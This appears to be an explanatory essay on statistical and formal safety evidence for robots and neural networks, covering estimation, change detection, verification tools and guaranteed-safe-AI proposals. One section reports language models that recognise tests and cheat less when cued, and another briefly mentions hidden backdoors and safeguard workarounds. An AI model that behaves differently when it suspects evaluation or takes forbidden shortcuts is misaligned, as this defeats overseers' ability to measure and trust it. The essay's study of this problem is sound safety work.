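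One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot. It gets into position successfully 90% of the time and then tries to pick. If the pick fails, it either starts again or gives up. Suppose a pick fails 30% of the time, which fits the paper's reference values, and call the unknown chance of trying again r. The overall success rate is then

0.63 / (1 − 0.27r)

If past missions succeeded 80% of the time, r must be about 0.79. The same model gives an expected energy use of 2.17/(1 − 0.27r), or about 2.76 units, even though nobody had recorded it.

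EPIK does this with distributions instead of single numbers. For example, a record of 200 missions becomes a distribution around 80% whose width reflects the number of missions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, then searches for the distributions of the unknown probabilities that best reproduce the observed data. In a controlled test with one unknown, the average results came within 0.004 of the reference values. The same equations produced those reference values, so the test shows that the search works but doesn't check whether the model describes a real robot.

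With more unknowns, different explanations can fit the observations equally well. A robot whose picks fail only 20% of the time and which tries again 56% of the time also succeeds in 80% of missions, but it uses about 2.31 units of energy instead of 2.76. Measuring mission times would distinguish the two. Gerasimou and Zhao therefore report a set of solutions instead of one answer. They also found that when the stated observations contradicted each other, no solution fitted well, so a poor fit is a useful warning. The method cannot detect a record that is consistent but out of date, and a prior equivalent to 200 missions in last year's orchard will slow learning in this year's.

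### Detecting a change

The simplest protection against old data is to estimate from only the last few hundred runs, or to apply an ageing factor that gradually reduces the weight of each observation. Other methods try to detect when a rate shifted, so that the estimator can restart from that point.

All of these trade speed against reliability. Suppose the warehouse robot normally brakes hard in 1% of crossings, and the engineer raises an alarm when a recent window contains too many hard stops.

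| | Last 200 crossings | Last 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stops expected at the normal rate | 2 | 10 |
| Hard stops that trigger an alarm | 7 | 20 |
| Chance of a false alarm at one check | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Chance of an alarm at one check, after the rate has been 3% for a full window | 39% | 98% |
| Crossings until the expected count reaches the alarm level, if the rate jumps to 20% | 27 | 53 |

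The short window detects a drastic change sooner but often misses a moderate one. The false-alarm figures apply to a single check. Checking after every crossing produces more false alarms, as with any repeated test.

The table uses hard stops because collisions are too rare to monitor. If the collision rate rose from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the first collision after the change would take 500 crossings on average, and the monitor could detect the change only after that accident. Hard stops are an imperfect substitute, though, because a dirty sensor that overlooks people could cause more collisions and fewer hard stops.

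Forgetting also weakens the safety claim. A record of 1,000 collision-free crossings supports a limit of about 1 in 330 with 95% confidence. An estimator that keeps only the latest 1,000 crossings can therefore never support the operator's limit of 1 in 1,000, however long the robot works safely. It is better to keep a short record to detect changes and a long one to support the claim. The engineer should shorten the long record only when there is good evidence of a change, because acting on a false alarm could discard months of valid crossings.

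### Checking whether the verified model still fits

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, attach a second probability to a guarantee, for whether it still applies. Their method is for systems that estimate their position or target from camera images, and has three steps:

1. In the original environment, measure how often each estimation error occurs in each part of the state space. Turn these frequencies into an interval model.
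2. Calculate the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
3. In the new environment, collect fresh data and form a posterior for the new error frequencies. Calculate the posterior probability that they lie inside the old intervals.

The result is a nested statement, for example that the old model has a 75% probability of covering the new site and that, if it does, the robot succeeds at least 69% of the time.

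In one test, a simulated agent moved towards a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. In four new data sets from an unchanged environment, the probability that the model still fitted was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the estimates had a large constant error, this probability was zero to four decimal places, and the agent's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues had left out all smaller shifts because they could not classify them conclusively, and a gradual change would pass through that range.

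They also summarised the fit by the median over all parts of the state space, because parts with little data gave very low values. But the theorem behind the nested guarantee requires the model to fit everywhere. A new glare problem that affected a tenth of the aisle would barely move the median, even if every collision happened there.

The success guarantee was rather loose. It was 69% from the starting point, although the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each data set in the unchanged environment. With the paper's 99% interval, simply counting those successes supports a success rate of at least 99.5%, which is a stronger result than the nested guarantee gave from the same data. In a second test, a car that had to climb a hill had a guarantee of 99.91%, but only from states where it was already moving fast and needed about four of its 200 permitted steps to reach the top.

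The method makes more sense when complete runs are dangerous or expensive. To repeat step 3 in a new warehouse, the engineer needs camera images with known true positions, which a person could collect by pushing the switched-off robot along the aisle. Where the robot can run under supervision, counting failures is easier and better.

### Evidence after a software update

Updating the controller doesn't change the building, so traffic records, measured sensor noise and tests of an independent safety scanner may all remain useful. The record of safe crossings comes from the old version, but some of it can carry over to the new one if the engineer replays the logs.

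Suppose the old controller completed 3,000 crossings without a collision, and the engineer feeds the recorded observations to the new one. If the new controller makes all the same decisions in a crossing, the outcome would have been the same, so that crossing counts as evidence for the new version too. If all 3,000 match, the limit of 1 in 1,000 still holds. If 30 contain a different decision, the engineer cannot tell from the log what would have happened next. Counting all 30 as collisions gives an upper limit of about 1.4%, so the engineer should reproduce those scenes and test them first. The replay is valid only if the developer did not train or tune the new version on the same logs, because that would make the two controllers agree more often on these crossings than on others.

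Replay works for a small correction to a deterministic controller, but it is much less useful for a retrained network that brakes slightly differently everywhere. *PACT* (2026), a training method that tightens a robot's safety constraints in small steps, limits how much each update can change the policy. It bounds the average total variation distance between the old and new choice of action in the states that the old policy visits. But this distance is per decision and can add up over a run. With 600 decisions in a crossing, a distance of 0.00001 per decision could change the collision rate by up to 0.006, six times the operator's limit.

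Updates that follow an accident create a different bias. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The current version therefore always has a clean record. Suppose a developer makes ten fixes and the collision rate stays at exactly 1 in 1,000. If each new version gets its own test of 2,995 crossings, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. A claim about the latest version should therefore include the history of the earlier ones.

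### Extending operation in stages

Developers often begin with a few supervised runs and allow more as safe experience accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this practice bootstrapping and have analysed how much confidence it can justify.

A simple version of the argument starts with a belief θ that the robot practically never collides, perhaps because of its safety scanner. If the belief is wrong, each crossing is safe with some unknown probability s. After n safe crossings, the chance of a collision in the next m is

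(1 − θ) · sⁿ · (1 − sᵐ) / [θ + (1 − θ) · sⁿ]

The engineer doesn't know s and so uses the value that makes this chance largest. A robot that collides very often would have failed already, and one that collides very rarely will probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between. For long records, the answer depends only on the ratio of the next stage's length to the safe record's length. The table assumes that θ is 90%.

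| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a collision in it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the safe record | 0.4% |
| Equal to the safe record | 2.6% |
| Ten times the safe record | 7.3% |
| Any length, with no record | 10% |

An operator who repeatedly doubles the robot's total experience therefore accepts a risk of at most 2.6% at each stage. The risks cannot all be that high, since the chance of ever having a collision is at most 10%. Staging can help the operator detect a bad robot before committing to many crossings, although it doesn't make the robot safer.

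The calculation assumes that each stage resembles the one before. Early stages usually differ from later ones, because cautious operators start at night with a supervisor present. A thousand quiet crossings provide little evidence about the first busy afternoon, so it is better to extend the hours and the number of crossings separately. A major update also means returning the robot to an earlier stage.

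### Models that recognise a test

Testing a language model can itself change the conditions under which it operates. Nolan reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, and evidence from late 2026 shows how much this can matter.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models cheated on a programming task designed to tempt them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with one extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, it did so in 7%. The same line changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. But the comparison isolates the cue, since nothing else in the prompt changed. The model may also have suspected a test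 in some of the runs without the line, in which case 34% is too low for ordinary use.

If a tester had used only the version with the extra line, more runs would have narrowed the interval around 7% without moving it towards the 34% found without the line. Every run in such a test contains the line and no run in ordinary use does, so the total variation distance is 1 and the shift bound puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Reweighting can't help, because there are no runs without the line to give more weight to. This error resembles simulator bias, except that a more capable model can make it larger.

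In practice, testers seldom tell a model that it is being tested, so it matters how often models notice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card, or technical safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged the results. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card does not give the size or direction of the effect, which readers would need to correct the measured failure rates.

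Leaving out the affected runs would be a partial remedy if a tester could identify them reliably. Of 1,000 runs without a failure, 570 would remain, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.30% to 0.52%. This assumes that the remaining runs are typical of use. They may not be, since the most tempting and dangerous scenarios probably also look the most like tests.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also include a perfect score that is hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. According to Forkast, the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The 0% and 41.1% figures come from different tests,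 so they do not show that test awareness caused the perfect score. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on test awareness.

A drop from 48% to zero is still good evidence that something improved, at least in situations like the test. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a tester needs runs that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. The most direct source is a random sample of real tasks, reviewed afterwards, much like the fresh audit of the electricity grid, but any failures found this way will already have affected someone.

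## What statistical guarantees leave unproved

Random sampling can estimate how often a model fails, but it cannot rule out rare failures. Formal verification sometimes can, by proving that a neural network satisfies a property for every input in a given range. However, the proof covers only the property and environment that someone specified, so the model may still fail in other ways or under other conditions.

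### One network, two methods

Suppose two sensors on the warehouse robot measure the clear space ahead, one on the left (a) and one on the right (b), from 0 for blocked to 1 for nothing in range. A tiny network turns the readings into a speed, where 1 is full power. It has two ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into zero:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a)

speed = h₂ − h₁

The engineer wants to prove that the speed is never negative, because a negative speed would make the robot reverse. (The network and its figures are illustrative.) Three methods give increasingly tight bounds:

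1. Propagate ranges. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. The speed therefore lies between −1 and 1. This is too pessimistic, because a speed of −1 would require a to be 0 and 1 at the same time.
2. Propagate straight lines. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Using this limit for h₁ shows that the speed is at least (a + b − 1)/2, which is never below −0.5.
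3. Split into cases. If a is at least b, then h₁ = a − b and the speed equals b. Otherwise h₁ = 0 and the speed equals a. Neither can be negative, which proves the property.

So the network outputs the smaller of the two readings. Now suppose the motor cuts out at any speed above 0.999. This happens when both readings exceed 0.999, which covers 0.001², or one millionth, of the input space. If the engineer tests 100,000 pairs of readings drawn uniformly, there is a 90% chance that none of them triggers the fault. If none does, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 33,000, with 95% confidence.

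That limit is correct for uniform readings, but in an empty aisle both sensors read exactly 1, so the motor would cut out whenever the way was clear.

| Evidence | Every input | Inputs in use | An attacker's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the speed is never negative | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 100,000 uniform samples with no speed above 0.999 | No conclusion | Failure rate below 1 in 33,000, but only if readings in use are uniform too | No conclusion |

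The proof holds against an attacker only as long as the readings stay between 0 and 1. Randomized smoothing uses random samples to obtain a guarantee against attackers, but the guarantee applies only to a modified classifier.

### What current verifiers can prove

Modern verifiers automate these steps on graphics processors. They usually start by searching for a violation, following the network's gradient towards worse outputs. If they find none, they calculate bounds with straight lines, adjusting the lines' slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases and repeat. BaB-prob applies this last step, called branch and bound, to probabilities.

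An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs such tools on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

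| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice for a range of flight situations | 186 | 100% |
| Filter for chatbot questions | 4,000 | Same class for a box of inputs around a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 | 100% |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 100% |
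| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 200 | 61.5% |

These percentages are not success rates for networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems often removed the easy ones. They show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify, since they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. Large language models are also transformers, and one with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times larger than the bigger of these two vision transformers.

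Networks trained to be easier to verify tend to make more mistakes. One classifier of small photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, correctly classified 83.5% of ordinary test images and was provably correct under all such changes for 66.0% of them. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A verifier can also be wrong. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the reported input, but the competition accepted a reported proof unless another tool found a violation. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The proposers had already removed nearly all the problems with known violations, so the competition could not test whether the extra proofs were sound. They call for caution because ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported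 answers on other problems.

Another tool, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, a result its developer calls high-confidence but unsound. On 21 problems about image generators, it lost points for two answers.

Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Users then wouldn't have to trust the code that produced the proofs. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck came a close second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties.

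### Why some proofs take too long

Deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that violates a property is NP-complete. This means a violation is easy to check once found, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe to be hard. In one set of competition problems, for example, each network encodes a logic puzzle, and its output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution.

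*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that exact verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Adding random noise to the weights does not make it easy, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

Since a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, the most direct exact method is to check every piece. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of pieces can grow roughly as

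n^((ℓ − 1)d)

Froese, Grillo and colleagues concluded in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no exact method could do much better than this in the worst case. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n variables (Aaronson, 2026). The claim that checking every piece is essentially optimal is now unsupported. A much faster exact method may exist, but the refutation does not provide one.

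The NP-completeness result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also proved that verification is hard in a second sense, called W-hardness, which suggests that having few inputs doesn't make the problem easy. Those theorems remain valid too, but their implications for running times depend on a separate assumption. The refutation doesn't settle whether that assumption is true, though it removes one of the main reasons to believe it.

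The new algorithm doesn't change practical verification. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any puzzle that fits in a computer.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to typical problems. The aircraft networks in the competition have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so the formula allows up to about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, pieces. Three tools still solved all 186 problems, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem, because good bounds let them check huge numbers of pieces at once.

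### One failure in a billion hours

Proof is most attractive where testing is hopeless. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is exp(−λt), and a zero-failure test at 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%:

exp(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

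For λ = 1 in a billion, the test would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 identical machines running day and night would need 342 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

Two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli, made this limit well known among software engineers. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a Bayesian version. With a flat prior on λ, the posterior density after t failure-free hours is t · exp(−λt), and the chance of a further s hours without failure is

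∫ t · exp(−λt) · exp(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

If the future period is as long as the failure-free period already observed, the probability of surviving it is one half. Ten years of perfect operation therefore justify only an even chance of ten more, and a 99% chance of surviving those ten years would require 990 years of failure-free operation. A more optimistic prior would shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as good development practice, could justify a sufficiently optimistic one.

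Redundancy may reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate, provided that the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the warehouse robot has two collision detectors, each of which fails in 1 of 31,600 hours, and that a collision happens only if both fail in the same hour. With independent failures, this happens about once in a billion hours. Showing that one detector fails no more than once in 31,600 hours takes about 95,000 failure-free hours, which 20 robots could complete in under seven months.

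Butler and Finelli object that independence is itself an extremely strong claim. If both detectors learned from the same images, both might overlook a person under a reflective sheet. Joint failures once in 10 million hours would make the pair 100 times more dangerous than calculated, yet the test of each detector would almost certainly not reveal one. Ruling out joint failures by testing alone would again take 3 billion hours.

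Importance sampling can estimate very low failure rates in a simulator, but the estimate covers only the failure regions that the sampling finds, and it applies to the real system only as far as the simulator is accurate. A proof does not depend on counting failures in trials, but its assumptions also need evidence.

### What a proof takes for granted

Suppose an engineer proves that the warehouse robot always stops within 1.2 metres. The proof assumes a top speed of 2 metres per second and braking of at least 2 metres per second squared, so the stopping distance is at most 2²/(2 · 2), or 1 metre. On a wet floor, braking falls to 1.25 metres per second squared, which violates the proof's assumption. The robot then needs 1.6 metres to stop from top speed, so it can hit something 1.5 metres away even though the proof contains no mistake.

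The competition problems have similar gaps between what the tools prove and what a user would want to know:

- In one set, a classifier must recognise indoor objects when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.
- The filter for chatbot questions receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, which a separate language model helps produce. The proof covers the small filter but not the language model. A harmful question also escapes the proof if its numbers fall outside the chosen boxes.
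- In another set, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can describe every possible image mathematically, so the problem attaches a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position. The proof covers only images that this generator can produce.

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. In 2026, the competition's organisers tightened their rules because the old tolerance could have let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

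### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI safety around proofs of this kind despite these difficulties. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
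- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a machine that makes DNA, for instance, the specification might forbid any sequence that could help produce a pathogen. The world model would then have to predict which sequences are dangerous.

Some researchers argue that testing alone is not enough to guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A developer could also hide a backdoor that testers have practically no chance of finding without knowing its trigger. A system that recognises when it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

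Their example of what testing can show is rather generous. They write that if a car drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The zero-failure formula gives only 63% confidence in that claim, and 95% confidence would require 3 million miles without an intervention.

They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
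|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Improvised tests, then standard tests, then tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for failures, using only the outputs at level 4 and also the internal states at level 5 |
| 6–7 | Methods that would eventually cover every input if they ran forever, with level 7 trying the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | A limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
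| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. An ordinary confidence limit from random rollouts has no obvious place on this scale. Unlike levels 6 and 7, it gives a definite number after a finite test. But a 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so it isn't sound in the sense of level 9.

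Similar scales rank the other two parts. A world model can be anything from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a description derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest avoiding precise predictions of human behaviour where possible. The warehouse engineer's model could assume that forklift drivers may do anything their vehicles physically can, and the engineer could then prove that the robot avoids a collision in every case. This assumption makes the model much easier to defend, but may make the robot too cautious to cross the aisle.

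Critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that such guarantees can establish much about the physical world. Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof concerns symbols, and that the threats people worry about most are far too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a reliable model of the human body and its interactions with pathogens, which biologists are far from having. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

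Defenders reply that they aim to bound the probability of harm, not to achieve certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition accepts an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, and they want that limit to account for uncertainty about the world model. They add that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit.

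This reply answers the charge that the proposal promises the impossible, but it also brings back the problem of measuring small probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A crossing by the warehouse robot has 600 steps, so keeping the total risk below 1 in 1,000 requires ε to be below about 1 in 600,000 per step. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million independent steps without an error in the world model, or 3,000 crossings. The zero-failure test of the robot itself takes the same number of crossings.

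The proof would still let the engineer collect much of the evidence by watching the aisle before the robot arrived, and reuse it after a software update. But for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, collecting enough evidence about the world model would be as impractical as collecting enough about the robot. Only well-established physics or a very cautious model could avoid this problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can understand the world well enough to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a world model must be accurate about every plan the system might try.

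The proposal seems most promising for narrow systems with clear boundaries, such as one that translates a program into a safer programming language. In that case, the specification is that both versions behave the same way, and most of what has to be modeled is inside the computer. The proposal seems least promising for a general chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next.

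### Proving some parts and testing others

An engineer can use different methods for different parts of a system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions. The user divides a system into components and gives each one a contract that specifies what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. The tool then works out what the contracts together imply and records the evidence behind each conclusion.

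Their main example is a car that must brake automatically before it gets too close to the car in front. It measures the distance with three sensors and uses the median, or middle, reading:

- The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough.
- The laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow.
- The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee.

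When the car in front is wide and the air is clear, two of the three readings must be accurate. The median lies between two accurate readings or equals one of them, so it is accurate however badly the camera fails. This proves the contract for those conditions, so the user can concentrate the simulated tests on other conditions. The user can also prove that the control software brakes when the measured distance is too short, and measure the braking force separately. A final proof, checked by the program Lean, has to show that the car keeps a safe distance if all the contracts hold.

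Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simplified version of this braking system and on a drone. In both cases, it gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

The improvement comes from testing only the conditions that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof covers 80% of driving conditions and the engineer runs 3,000 tests in the other 20% without a failure. The failure probability in that 20% is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so the overall failure probability is below 0.2 · 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. Spreading the same 3,000 tests over all conditions would support a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

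This result depends heavily on the manufacturers' guarantees. If one of the sensors fails to meet its guarantee in 1 of 1,000 supposedly safe conditions, and each such case could cause a crash, the limit rises by 0.8 · 0.001 to a total of 0.001, which cancels the whole benefit. The engineer also needs evidence for the 20% figure, since a rainier region would have more conditions outside the proof. An inspector can use the tool's record of assumptions to see which claims to check.

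Dividing the system up can also save work after an update because, as Vin and colleagues point out, the components that didn't change don't need new tests. This is safe for a contract proved for every input, but a tested contract covers only the conditions that arose in the tests. If new control software brakes later, for example, the camera will see other cars from closer up, and its old test results may no longer apply even though the camera hasn't changed.
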